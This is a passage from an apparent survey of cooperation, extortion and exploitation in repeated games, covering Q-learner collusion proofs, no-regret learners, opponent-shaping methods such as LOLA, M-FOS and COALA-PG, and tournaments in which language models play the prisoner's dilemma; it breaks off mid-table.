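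Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learners who remember one round can go from constant defection to win-stay-lose-shift. They studied self-play, in which both players use the same set of Q-values. The first condition is that win-stay-lose-shift must be worth keeping. If one player defects during mutual cooperation, it earns T, then P while both defect, and then R again. Without the deviation it would have earned R throughout. Cooperating is therefore better when

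T + δP < R + δR, that is, when δ > (T − R)/(R − P).

With the usual payoffs, the right-hand side is exactly 1, so no δ below 1 is large enough. The same is true of the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the two sets of payoffs we have used most.

It does apply to the investment game with g = 1.8 and δ = 0.6, the values Bertrand and colleagues used in their experiments. The payoffs are then T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8. Without exploration, learning goes through three stages.

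1. Both players always defect. Their Q-value for defecting after mutual defection falls toward 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. If their Q-value for cooperating there started between 5 and 6.5, cooperation eventually looks better, and both try it.
2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between both cooperating and both defecting. The Q-value for defecting after mutual cooperation falls toward 6.5. If the Q-value for cooperating there started between 6.5 and 9, both players switch to cooperating.
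3. Both now cooperate in every round, and the Q-value for doing so rises toward 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9.

The players therefore have to start with optimistic Q-values for cooperation. If their initial Q-value for cooperating after mutual defection is below 5, they never try it.

Self-play also removes the main obstacle to leaving mutual defection, which is that one player has to cooperate alone. The players share their Q-values, so without exploration they always make the same move. Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to players who explore, provided they do so rarely and each adjustment is small. In their experiments, no runs reached cooperation when players explored 20 percent of the time. Neural networks trained by a related method also went from constant defection to win-stay-lose-shift.

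Bertrand and colleagues call the assumption of self-play the main limitation of their proof. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which Q-learners with separate Q-values still cooperated most of the time, though they moved between several strategies. These results make it less likely that cooperation depends entirely on self-play, but there is no proof for separate learners yet. The proof also doesn't show how unequal learners would divide the gains, because players with the same Q-values have the same prospects. Economists in this field view cooperation less favorably than most game theorists do, because cooperation between pricing algorithms means higher prices for customers.

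### No-regret learners

Some learning methods come with a guarantee about how well they do against any opponent. A learner's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by making the best single move in every round, assuming that the other player's moves stayed the same. A no-regret learner's average regret per round approaches zero as the game goes on. One example is multiplicative weights, in which the learner chooses moves at random but gives more weight to moves that would have earned more so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that its average regret over n rounds can be kept below

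2h√(ln k/n),

where k is the number of moves and payoffs range from 0 to h. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.083.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this guarantee rules out lasting cooperation. With the other player's moves held fixed, the learner gets 2 less from cooperating than from defecting in a round where the other player cooperates, and 1 less otherwise. A learner with an average regret of at most 0.083 can therefore cooperate in no more than about 8 percent of rounds. Against tit-for-tat, it ends up with little more than 1 a round. Steady cooperation would have earned it 3, but regret doesn't measure this loss because it is calculated as if tit-for-tat would have made the same moves regardless of what the learner did.

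The guarantee at least protects the learner from exploitation in this game. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that if a no-regret learner has only two moves, an exploiter can't average more than its Stackelberg payoff in the long run. The Stackelberg payoff here is the most the exploiter could get by committing to a fixed mix of moves. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, it is just P.

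With three moves, the exploiter can do better. Here is their example with a small payoff set to 0.01. The exploiter chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The exploiter's Stackelberg payoff is 0. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, which gives the exploiter −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whichever column the learner chooses.

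Suppose the exploiter plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the learner always chooses the column with the highest total so far. After 500 rounds, the totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right, so the learner has been playing Left. Five rounds of Bottom bring Left down to 0. Right then leads, and the learner plays it until the end of the game, when Middle gets back to 0. The exploiter earns 2 in each of about 495 rounds, an average of 0.99 a round over the whole game.

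The learner earns about 0 in total, but it has no regret, because playing Left throughout would have earned −495 and playing Middle or Right would have earned 0. The same plan works in long games against any mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely chooses a move whose total payoff so far is far below that of the best move. Multiplicative weights and several other popular methods are mean-based.

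A stricter standard, low swap regret, prevents this. Swap regret measures how much more the learner would have earned by switching from one move to another in only the rounds where it played the first. In the example, the learner would have earned about 495 more by replacing every Right with Middle. Deng and colleagues proved that an exploiter can't average more than its Stackelberg payoff in the long run against a learner whose average swap regret approaches zero.

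This protection can take a long time to work. Hartline gives a game in which an exploiter with a Stackelberg payoff of 0 can earn r/ε a round, where r is the learner's average swap regret and ε is what the learner would gain by switching to its best reply. If ε is 0.01, an average regret of 0.005 lets the exploiter earn 0.5 a round. Hartline also notes that learners need stronger guarantees in games with private information or several moves in sequence.

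### How much an exploiter has to know

The exploiter in the three-column game needs to know both players' payoffs and that the learner is mean-based. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies exploiters who get such information from advice about the learner's algorithm.

Finding the best plan is much harder in large games. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that no efficient method can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan, unless P = NP. This holds for a broad class of mean-based learners, even if the exploiter knows the learner's exact rule. But the proof uses games in which the number of available moves grows with the number of rounds. The result gives the learner little protection in a small game like the one above, where the exploiter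 only has to switch rows halfway through.

Exploiters also gain much less in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Any extra payoff for the exploiter adds to the learner's regret, so the average gain per round must shrink to zero. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) gives strategies that push the regret of a common class of learners close to the maximum their guarantees allow. With a well-chosen learning rate, the total gain grows with the square root of the number of rounds, which over a million rounds averages on the order of a thousandth of a point per round. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that random errors in the learner's record of its payoffs don't necessarily remove this gain.

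The repeated prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum, and even a learner with no swap regret can end up with an unfairly small share. Suppose a learner chooses between two whole strategies, always-cooperate and always-defect, and tries each for a long match before choosing again. If the other player commits to extortion, the learner earns more from always-cooperate than from always-defect. It therefore learns to cooperate almost every time, with no regret of either kind, and the extortioner gets its full share.

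## Learners that take other learners into account

An extortioner using a strategy supplied by a theorist can get its full share from a naive learner. Learning-aware agents can find such strategies themselves, because they take into account how their behaviour changes what the other player learns. A learning-aware agent usually extorts a player that doesn't learn this way, but two learning-aware agents sometimes end up cooperating fully and earning the same amount.

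### A game played over the other's updates

Suppose two players play a series of matches, each with many rounds, and the second player adjusts its strategy after each match. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole series as one larger game for the first player.

- The state of the larger game is the pair of strategies the players are using.
- A move is the first player's choice of strategy for the next match.
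- The payoff from a move is what the first player earns in that match.
- Between matches, the second player's learning rule changes its strategy, and so changes the state.

A player who wants the highest total payoff may accept a bad match now if it teaches the other player to behave in a way that benefits the first player later. A naive learner ignores this possibility.

Most of the experiments below again use the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. Some researchers subtract 2 from every payoff, which doesn't affect the players' incentives. Adding the 2 back makes the scores comparable.

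### Looking one step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the first widely used shaping method. A LOLA learner predicts a naive partner's next learning step and adjusts its own strategy to make that step more useful to itself.

Suppose Y uses LOLA, X is naive, and each has one number to adjust, y and x. Let V_Y and V_X be their long-run payoffs. Y then changes y in proportion to

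∂V_Y/∂y + η × (∂V_Y/∂x) × (∂²V_X/∂x∂y).

The first term is the slope that a naive learner would follow. The second, the shaping term, is the product of three quantities: the size η of X's learning step, how much Y gains when x rises, and how much a rise in y increases X's incentive to raise x. When the learners have more numbers to adjust, the shaping term is a sum of such products. X's payoff matters to Y only because it determines how X learns.

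This rule lets a LOLA learner escape mutual defection, where two naive learners get stuck. As in the previous section, X cooperates after mutual defection with a small probability x, and Y responds by cooperating once with probability r. X then averages about x(2r − 1) and Y about x(2 − r). The slope of Y's payoff with respect to r is −x, because responding lowers its payoff by 1 each time, so a naive Y never learns to reward X. A LOLA Y adds the shaping term η × (2 − r) × 2, which is 4η when r is 0. If x is 0.01 and η is 0.1, the two terms are −0.01 and 0.4, so Y raises r. Once r exceeds 1/2, X gains by cooperating.

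Foerster and colleagues ran 50 pairs of LOLA learners with exact slopes. These pairs played like tit-for-tat about 81 percent of the time and averaged a payoff of 0.94. Pairs of naive learners did so 21 percent of the time and averaged 0.02. A learner did better with LOLA than with naive learning whichever of the two its partner used. When a learner assumed that its partner also used LOLA, both players' payoffs fell slightly.

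LOLA has three weaknesses. A LOLA learner needs to know or estimate its partner's strategy and payoffs, it looks only a step or so ahead, and it assumes that its partner is naive even when the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each learner expects to shape the other without having to adapt. In a version of chicken that Lu and colleagues tested, a crash gives each driver a payoff of −100 and no other outcome gives less than −1. Two LOLA learners averaged about −86 in this game, because each kept driving straight to teach the other to swerve.

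### Shaping over many updates

Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, doesn't need a formula for how the partner learns. An M-FOS agent plays the larger game thousands of times and learns by trial and error which sequence of strategies earns the most. Each play of the larger game lasts for 100 of the partner's updates, and the table gives the average payoffs over those updates.

| Average payoff to | against M-FOS | against naive learner | against LOLA |
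|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 0.99 | 1.49 | 1.27 |
| Naive learner | −0.14 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| LOLA | −0.09 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

The naive learner does better against LOLA than against another naive learner, so being shaped can benefit it. Against M-FOS, however, it averages less than 0, the payoff it could get by always defecting. Strict extortion can't push a partner below that payoff. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner has become cooperative, then alternates between an extortionate strategy and plain defection, and the learner adjusts too slowly to protect itself. Lu and colleagues also tried a partner that saw each new M-FOS strategy in advance and switched to the best reply to it. M-FOS then settled on something close to a zero-determinant extortion strategy and averaged 1.29.

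The result against LOLA is less certain because Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better score. With the other method, M-FOS and LOLA cooperated and earned about 0.97 each.

Two M-FOS agents cooperated only after a special training schedule. At first, each agent faced only naive learners. Lu and colleagues then gradually replaced all of these with other M-FOS agents. The agents ended up playing roughly tit-for-tat.

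In these small games, an M-FOS agent could still see its partner's current strategy. In the Coin Game, where a red and a blue player collect coins on a small grid, it saw only past play. Any coin is worth 1 point, but when a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other player loses 2 points. M-FOS averaged about 44 points against a naive learner, which lost about 25. SHAPER, which *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes as a simpler form of M-FOS, uses a single network that remembers earlier matches.

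Another method, Advantage Alignment, builds reciprocity into the learning rule. A move's advantage to a player is how much better it is for that player than the player's usual result. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the rule adds to a move's own advantage a term proportional to

(the learner's own past advantages) × (the move's advantage to the other player).

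The learner favours moves that help the other player when play has gone well for it, and moves that hurt them when play has gone badly.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

LOLA and M-FOS learners pursue only their own payoffs and exploit naive partners, so it's surprising that pairs of them cooperate. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains this in three steps. The researchers first tested the explanation with memory-one strategies, for which they could calculate every gradient exactly.

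**Learning-aware agents extort naive ones.** In this setup, a learning-aware agent keeps its strategy fixed while a naive partner makes a series of updates. The agent then changes its strategy to raise its total payoff over the series. Even agents that started by always defecting learned to reward cooperation, for the same reason Y did in the LOLA example. Their final strategies closely resembled zero-determinant extortion.

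**Two extortioners become cooperative when they learn from playing each other.** The extortionate strategy (5/7, 0, 5/7, 0) cooperates with probability 5/7 after its opponent cooperates and never after its opponent defects. Against an unconditional cooperator, it averages 9/7 per round, three times the cooperator's 3/7. If two players both use it, they end up defecting against each other. If one then cooperates, it loses 1 but gains 10/7 on average in the next round alone. Neither agent sees the other learn during a match, so each treats the other's strategy as fixed and adjusts to it, just as a naive learner would. Each therefore gives in to the other's extortion by cooperating more.

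This argument doesn't guarantee full cooperation. Each agent also gains by cooperating more often after the other has defected, which weakens the other's reason to cooperate. If both agents became lenient too quickly, they could start defecting again. In Meulemans and colleagues' simulations, they ended up cooperating instead.

**Learning-aware agents reach cooperation when their group includes naive learners, but not when they play only each other.** In a mixed group, a learning-aware agent sometimes faces naive learners, which gives it a reason to reward cooperation instead of always defecting. It also faces other learning-aware agents, whose extortion gives it a reason to cooperate more. Together, these incentives led to cooperation in the simulations, even when every learning-aware agent started out defecting. Without naive learners, nobody's strategy changes while an agent is observing,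 so the agents get no information about how rewarding cooperation could change a partner's behavior, and they all keep defecting.

Always-defect is not an equilibrium in the mixed group, because a defector could earn more by sometimes cooperating after it has exploited its partner. Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium either, because the agents found slightly different strategies that taught naive learners to cooperate faster and still led the agents to cooperate fully with each other.

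### When the agents have to learn from play

Meulemans and colleagues then replaced the exact calculations with a learning rule called COALA-PG, which uses only what an agent observes during play. Each agent was a neural network with a memory spanning a series of 20 ten-round matches. Its partner was a naive learner three quarters of the time and another learning-aware agent otherwise. Nobody told the agents which kind they were facing, but they learned to extort the naive learners and cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the naive learners, the agents again failed to cooperate.

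The outcome depended on the details of the learning rule. Each naive learner averaged its experience over 16 parallel matches before updating, so a single move had about a sixteenth of its usual effect on the update. But that update affected all 16 of the next matches. COALA-PG weighs these two effects correctly. The rule that M-FOS uses for neural networks gives too much weight to the current match, and groups trained with it ended up defecting. M-FOS agents did cooperate when their learning-aware partners used COALA-PG, and both averaged about 0.85.

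Meulemans and colleagues also tested a larger game, CleanUp-lite, played on a 20-cell grid. Two players earn points by picking apples, which grow only if someone keeps a nearby river clean. Either player can also freeze the other for five steps. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning. The naive learners still earned more with COALA-PG agents than with the other shaping agents, because the river was cleaner and more apples grew. When COALA-PG agents faced each other, they divided the work more evenly and froze each other less often than agents trained with the other methods.

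### Why looking further ahead can backfire

Meulemans and colleagues paired two LOLA learners, each of which predicts its partner's learning updates. The two cooperated when they predicted a few updates ahead, but earned little when they predicted 20.

A LOLA learner starts from its partner's actual strategy and simulates how a naive learner would change it. After one or two simulated steps, the predicted partner is still close to the real one. The LOLA learner therefore adapts to the real partner's extortion while also trying to shape the partner's behavior, and these two pressures produce cooperation in a mixed group. After 20 simulated steps, the predicted partner has already given in, so the LOLA learner chooses the best strategy against a partner much more compliant than the real one.

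Both learners make this mistake, so both demand a large share and neither gets it. Meulemans and colleagues checked this by fixing one of the resulting strategies and training a new naive learner against it. The naive learner accepted an unfair share, so the strategy was extortion rather than unconditional defection. LOLA learners that predicted far ahead did better when they also followed the ordinary gradient of their payoff against the real partner.

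### Adapting within a single match

The agents in these mixed groups are either fast naive learners or slower learning-aware ones. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that a single agent can be both. They trained neural networks to play 100-round matches, choosing each move based on the whole history of the match. Half the time a network faced another learning network, and the other half it faced a memory-one player with five randomly drawn probabilities, including one for the opening move. The networks had to work out from the play which kind of opponent they faced.

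Weis and colleagues trained networks with two methods. In one, each network learned directly from its own payoffs. In the other, called Predictive Policy Improvement, each network learned to predict how a match would continue and chose its moves by simulating the next 15 rounds. Both methods led the networks to cooperate with each other in experiments with ten random seeds. The researchers then separated the process into three steps to find out why.

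1. They trained a network only against random memory-one players. It learned to recognise an opponent's strategy during a match and switch to the best reply. Its internal parameters stayed fixed during the match, so it adapted only by responding to the history of play, which is called in-context learning.
2. They froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort it, because the frozen network still adapted to whatever its opponent rewarded.
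3. They let two of these extortionate networks train against each other. Each pushed the other toward cooperation during a match, and training then made these changes lasting.

An agent can therefore be extorted even after its training has ended. The ability to find a good reply to an unfamiliar opponent is useful, but an opponent who can predict those replies can exploit it.

Cooperation collapsed in both variations that Weis and colleagues tried. In the first, networks trained only against each other. Without a variety of opponents, they had no reason to learn to adapt during a match, so an extortioner could not shape their play, and they defected. In the second, the researchers kept the mixed pool but identified the opponent before each match. The networks could then learn to play differently against random opponents and learning networks, and they defected against each other. The second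 result doesn't show that openness about strategies destroys cooperation, because networks were told the exact strategy of a random opponent but only that a learning opponent was a learner.

The middle steps worked less reliably when networks learned directly from their payoffs. The extortioner then averaged about 1.25, compared with 0.9 for the simulation method, but it used an irregular strategy that seemed to exploit quirks of the frozen network. When two such extortioners trained against each other, they first moved toward cooperation, but some pairs later returned to defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

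Each game lasts exactly 100 rounds, and players who know which round is last have a reason to defect throughout. But Weis and colleagues argue that their small networks behave roughly as they would in an endless game. A more capable network might learn to count rounds and defect near the end, and its partner might then learn to defect earlier.

### Attempts to reproduce the results

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest independent check in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, where they tried to reproduce each shaping method's published results before comparing the methods. M-FOS again exploited naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma by about as much as first reported. Its schedule of starting with naive partners and moving to learning-aware ones also led to almost full cooperation, but in the Coin Game it passed the check in only one of three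 runs.

COALA-PG has no public code, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt it from its description. Their version learned to extort naive learners faster than the original, but it did not reproduce cooperation in mixed groups, even in a second attempt with the original number of training steps. The rebuilt version may differ from the original in some important way. Weis and colleagues' result supports the same explanation, but several of the same researchers worked on both papers, so it isn't an independent replication. The evidence for extortion of naive learners is therefore much stronger than the evidence for cooperation in mixed groups.

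Lee and colleagues failed in all six attempts to reproduce Advantage Alignment's prisoner's dilemma result, although they again had to rebuild part of the method. The method from *LOQA* (2024), which shapes a partner's behavior by estimating what the partner's moves are worth to that partner, succeeded in one of six runs.

Lee and colleagues also introduced a method called DUOS. They trained a network to produce a learning rule, instead of designing one themselves, using only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it had seen. They then held a tournament with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds and could learn between matches. The table shows some of the average scores per round.

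| Pair | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS and naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| DUOS and DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| DUOS and SHAPER | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| DUOS and M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| M-FOS and rebuilt COALA-PG | 1.25 | 1.18 |

DUOS exploits naive learners and cooperates with copies of itself, much as Meulemans and colleagues' agents did. It exploits naive learners by continually changing its strategy. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 93 percent of rounds and DUOS in 16 percent. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final strategy from the start, the naive learner cooperated only 14 percent of the time.

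The cooperation between copies of DUOS is weaker evidence, because when DUOS played a copy of itself during training, Lee and colleagues credited both players with the average of their two payoffs. This directly rewarded each player for raising their joint payoff, so we can't tell how much of their cooperation came from mutual shaping.

When different kinds of shaping agent were paired, every pair in the table scored well below 3, and some earned little more than they would have from mutual defection. One likely reason is that M-FOS, SHAPER and the rebuilt COALA-PG had trained only against naive learners, so they had learned to extort but had never had to adapt to another extortioner. Learning-aware agents may therefore need to train with similar agents in order to cooperate, and may not cooperate with strangers.

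### What makes the outcome fair

Learning-aware agents reach a fair outcome only when they can shape each other equally. Meulemans and colleagues expect a COALA-PG agent to extort a LOLA learner, because it would repeatedly watch the LOLA learner's whole course of learning, while the LOLA learner could never watch it change. They considered this match unfair to LOLA, so they did not run it. Being learning-aware therefore gives no lasting protection, because an agent that learns more slowly or looks further ahead can treat another learning-aware agent as naive.

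Naive learners are still extorted in all these experiments, even though their presence helps the learning-aware agents cooperate with each other. In Meulemans and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a new naive learner also arrives with each new series of matches. If these learners could choose how to learn, they would have a reason to become learning-aware too, and the group would have no naive learners left. Lu and colleagues' M-FOS agents were still cooperating after all their naive partners had been phased out, which suggests that cooperation can survive this change if it happens gradually. A group that is all learning-aware from the start has no naive learners to help it begin cooperating.

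The games also make fairness easier to reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game and CleanUp-lite, the two players could swap places without changing the game. Mutual extortion pushes both players to cooperate more, and in the symmetric prisoner's dilemma full cooperation gives them equal payoffs, although nothing in the explanation makes them care about equality. In the unequal donation game from the previous section, full cooperation gives one player 4 and the other 1. If mutual extortion led to full cooperation there too, the outcome would be efficient but unequal.

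In the version of chicken that Lee and colleagues used, both players get 3 if they both swerve and 0 if neither does and they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. M-FOS and SHAPER crashed so often that they averaged 0.06 and 0.26 against each other. DUOS, using the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, did about as badly against both. The naive learner gave way to M-FOS and SHAPER and averaged 0.98 against each. It finished second out of seven in the tournament, ahead of M-FOS, SHAPER and DUOS.

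## Language models in repeated games

A language model starts a game with a great deal of knowledge, unlike the learning agents in the previous section, which knew nothing about a game until they had played it. Its developer trains it first to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, including decades of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, and then to follow instructions. It may therefore tend to cooperate from the first round.

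How models behave as released is a separate question from how they behave after researchers train them on a game's payoffs. A released model's parameters stay fixed while it plays, so it can adapt only to the history of play in its prompt, the text it receives before each answer. The newest models in the experiments below include GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Many of the others are older or cheaper, and none of the experiments used the leading laboratories' strongest current models.

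### Retaliation and forgiveness, move by move

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in seven tournaments, most of them against ten fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each move, a model received the rules, the chance that the match would end after each round, and up to 20 earlier moves, and had to explain its reasoning before choosing. Most tournaments began with two copies of each of twelve players. High scorers gained copies between phases and low scorers lost them.

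The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

These chances correspond to continuation probabilities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. Cooperating with tit-for-tat is a best reply only if that probability is at least 2/3, so a player who wants a high score should stop cooperating in the third case. Gemini did, and its numbers grew from two to 16 of the 24 players. GPT-4o mini never defected first and had died out by the third phase. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75 percent chance of ending but still cooperated to build trust.

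Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the population counts could easily have been different. The cooperation rates are more reliable because they are based on many moves.

The last tournament had four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, a program that guesses its opponent's strategy and a program that moves at random. Payne and Alloui-Cros recorded how often each model cooperated after each outcome, in the order we have used for memory-one strategies. If we treat each model's frequencies as a fixed strategy, we can calculate how that model would do in long games against opponents it did not meet.

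| Model | (CC, CD, DC, DD) | Cooperation with an unconditional cooperator | Constant defector's score | Scores of a three-to-one extortioner and the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | (0.992, 0.091, 0.159, 0.151) | 95% | 1.57 | 1.58 and 1.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | (0.996, 0.473, 0.323, 0.163) | 99% | 1.94 | 2.15 and 1.38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | (0.987, 0.626, 0.647, 0.397) | 98% | 3.06 | 3.02 and 1.67 |

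Gemini defected after 91 percent of the rounds in which it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, while Claude 3 Haiku did so after only 37 percent. Claude 3 Haiku forgives so readily that a constant defector would earn slightly more against it than the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation. Its cooperation frequencies fail both of Akin's conditions for a good strategy.

All three models would mostly cooperate with a partner that always cooperates. They defected after only about 1 percent of rounds of mutual cooperation, so their play would rarely reveal that a partner does not retaliate. But when Gemini defected and its partner cooperated, Gemini defected again 84 percent of the time.

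No extortioner took part, so the last column is only an estimate. By this estimate, an extortioner would earn more than 3 only against Claude 3 Haiku, and barely so. Against the German students described earlier, a similar program averaged 1.92, between the estimates for Gemini and GPT-4o mini. The models might respond differently in actual play, because they can see a pattern of exploitation over many rounds. Their responses also depend on the other players. Among the ten classic programs, GPT-4o mini forgave only 16 percent of the defections against it, compared with 47 percent here.

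The matches in this tournament were also short, averaging about ten rounds. In the experiments with people, extortion outperformed generosity only when the subjects had 500 rounds and knew they faced a program. A ten-round match would give a model little time to learn that giving in raises its score and little reason to hold out for better terms.

Gemini cooperated in 93 percent of rounds in the last tournament, its highest rate in any tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that it recognised more sophisticated opponents. A simpler explanation is that its opponents defected less, so it retaliated less. After mutual cooperation, Gemini cooperated as often as it had among the classic programs, though it forgave slightly more often.

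### A few players who always defect

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, tested how newer models respond to opponents who never cooperate. They placed 104 agents on a network where each had about six neighbours, and every pair of neighbours played five rounds. Five agents had instructions to defect every time. The others had ordinary personal profiles and saw the last three rounds with each neighbour, along with short notes they had written.

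When GPT-5.5 played all the agents, the cooperation rate was 0.954 without the defectors and 0.830 with them. With GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, the rates were 0.779 and 0.654.

Both rates include the defectors' own moves, which explains part of the fall. Without those moves, the cooperation rate of ordinary GPT-5.5 agents fell from 95 percent to about 87 percent. If the defectors had an average number of neighbours, they took part in only about 5 percent of the ordinary agents' games. Refusing to cooperate in those games alone would have lowered the ordinary agents' rate to no lower than about 91 percent, so they must also have become less cooperative with each other.

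In five of the individual games Chen and colleagues describe, the ordinary agent cooperated in the first round and defected from then on. In another, it retaliated once, cooperated twice more to give its neighbour another chance, and then gave up. These agents clearly could retaliate, but the defectors, unlike an extortioner, never made it worthwhile to give in.

### Strategies that models write in advance

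Researchers can ask a model to describe a complete strategy, rather than choose one move at a time, and then turn the description into a program. Willis and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) later used it to compare four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For each style of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. The resulting programs played matches of 1,000 rounds.

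Players with the three attitudes then competed in populations of twelve. Players with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and each new player replaced another, until only one attitude remained. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from four Chinese laboratories. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs in which the aggressive attitude took over. The first three results columns are for populations that began with four players of each attitude, and the last is for populations that began with eight aggressive players.

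| Model | Direct prompt | Disguised prompt | Direct prompt, with errors | Direct prompt, aggressive majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 5 | 24 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 19 | 31 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 12 | 14 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 13 | 42 | 37 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 | 14 | 44 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 21 | 35 | 45 |

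If payoffs had no effect, the aggressive attitude would take over in a third of runs when all attitudes started equally common and in two thirds when it started in the majority. With the direct prompt and no errors, it took over much less often than this in both cases, for every model.

Aggressive strategies did badly because the cooperative strategies retaliated. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated, for example, and its cooperative ones cooperated with them in only 0.1 percent of rounds. Both earned about 1 point per round in these matches, while cooperative strategies earned 3 from each other. Because matches lasted 1,000 rounds, the points lost to exploitation in the first round were also negligible.

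The models wrote aggressive strategies because the prompt asked for them, so these results don't show which attitude a model would choose for itself. The neutral strategies come closest to showing this. With the direct prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's neutral strategies cooperated with one another in 88 percent of rounds, and those of the other seven models did so in practically every round.

The cooperative attitude won more runs than either of the others for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt in Zúñiga Bolívar's first experiment, but for only six of the twelve with the Chinese models. This difference means little, because cooperative and neutral strategies play almost identically with each other and chance largely decides which of them takes over, as in neutral drift. When Zúñiga Bolívar had a different model convert a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies into programs, the cooperative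 attitude led in nine combinations instead of six, while the aggressive share changed by at most four percentage points. With the direct prompt, the aggressive share averages 5 percent for both groups of models, and models differ much more within each group than between the groups.

### Recognising a famous game

A model that has read about Axelrod's tournaments may simply repeat their lessons. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorization was of limited use in their tournaments because the matches had random lengths and the models sometimes played each other. But a model doesn't need to have seen a particular match to know that tit-for-tat does well, or that defecting is best when the game is about to end.

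The disguised prompts in the table test this objection more directly. They described the game as a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, without game-theoretic terms. With these prompts, the aggressive attitude took over more often for all eight models. Cooperation may therefore look more secure when models recognise the game than it would be in an unfamiliar setting. This seems to be partly because the aggressive strategies that models wrote for the direct prompt were often crude. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned 45 percent as much as its cooperative ones with the direct prompt and 83 percent as much with the disguised prompt.

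Asking a model to criticise and revise its own strategies also made the aggressive attitude take over more often for all eight models. But the revised strategies were not always very aggressive. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies averaged 1.00 against each other before revision and 2.43 afterwards. They could reach 2.43 only by cooperating much of the time, so a takeover by such strategies doesn't mean that cooperation has collapsed.

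Errors did more damage. When one move in ten was switched to its opposite, the aggressive attitude did better for every model and style of prompt. Reciprocating strategies are vulnerable to mistakes, and this seems to include those written by language models.

### Changes that should make no difference

A player may cooperate often because it is responding to its partner or because it habitually cooperates with anyone. Researchers can look for habits by changing something that shouldn't affect the player's choice.

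Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by numbers from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves every best reply unchanged. Each of five models played against a copy of itself in five languages, for 10,000 games in total. The players knew that each game would last ten rounds. Each player's prompt described it as either cooperative or selfish. The last two columns show how many percentage points more often a model cooperated when described as cooperative than when described as selfish.

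| Model | Cooperation across payoff scales | Effect at 0.01 and 0.1 | Effect at larger scales |
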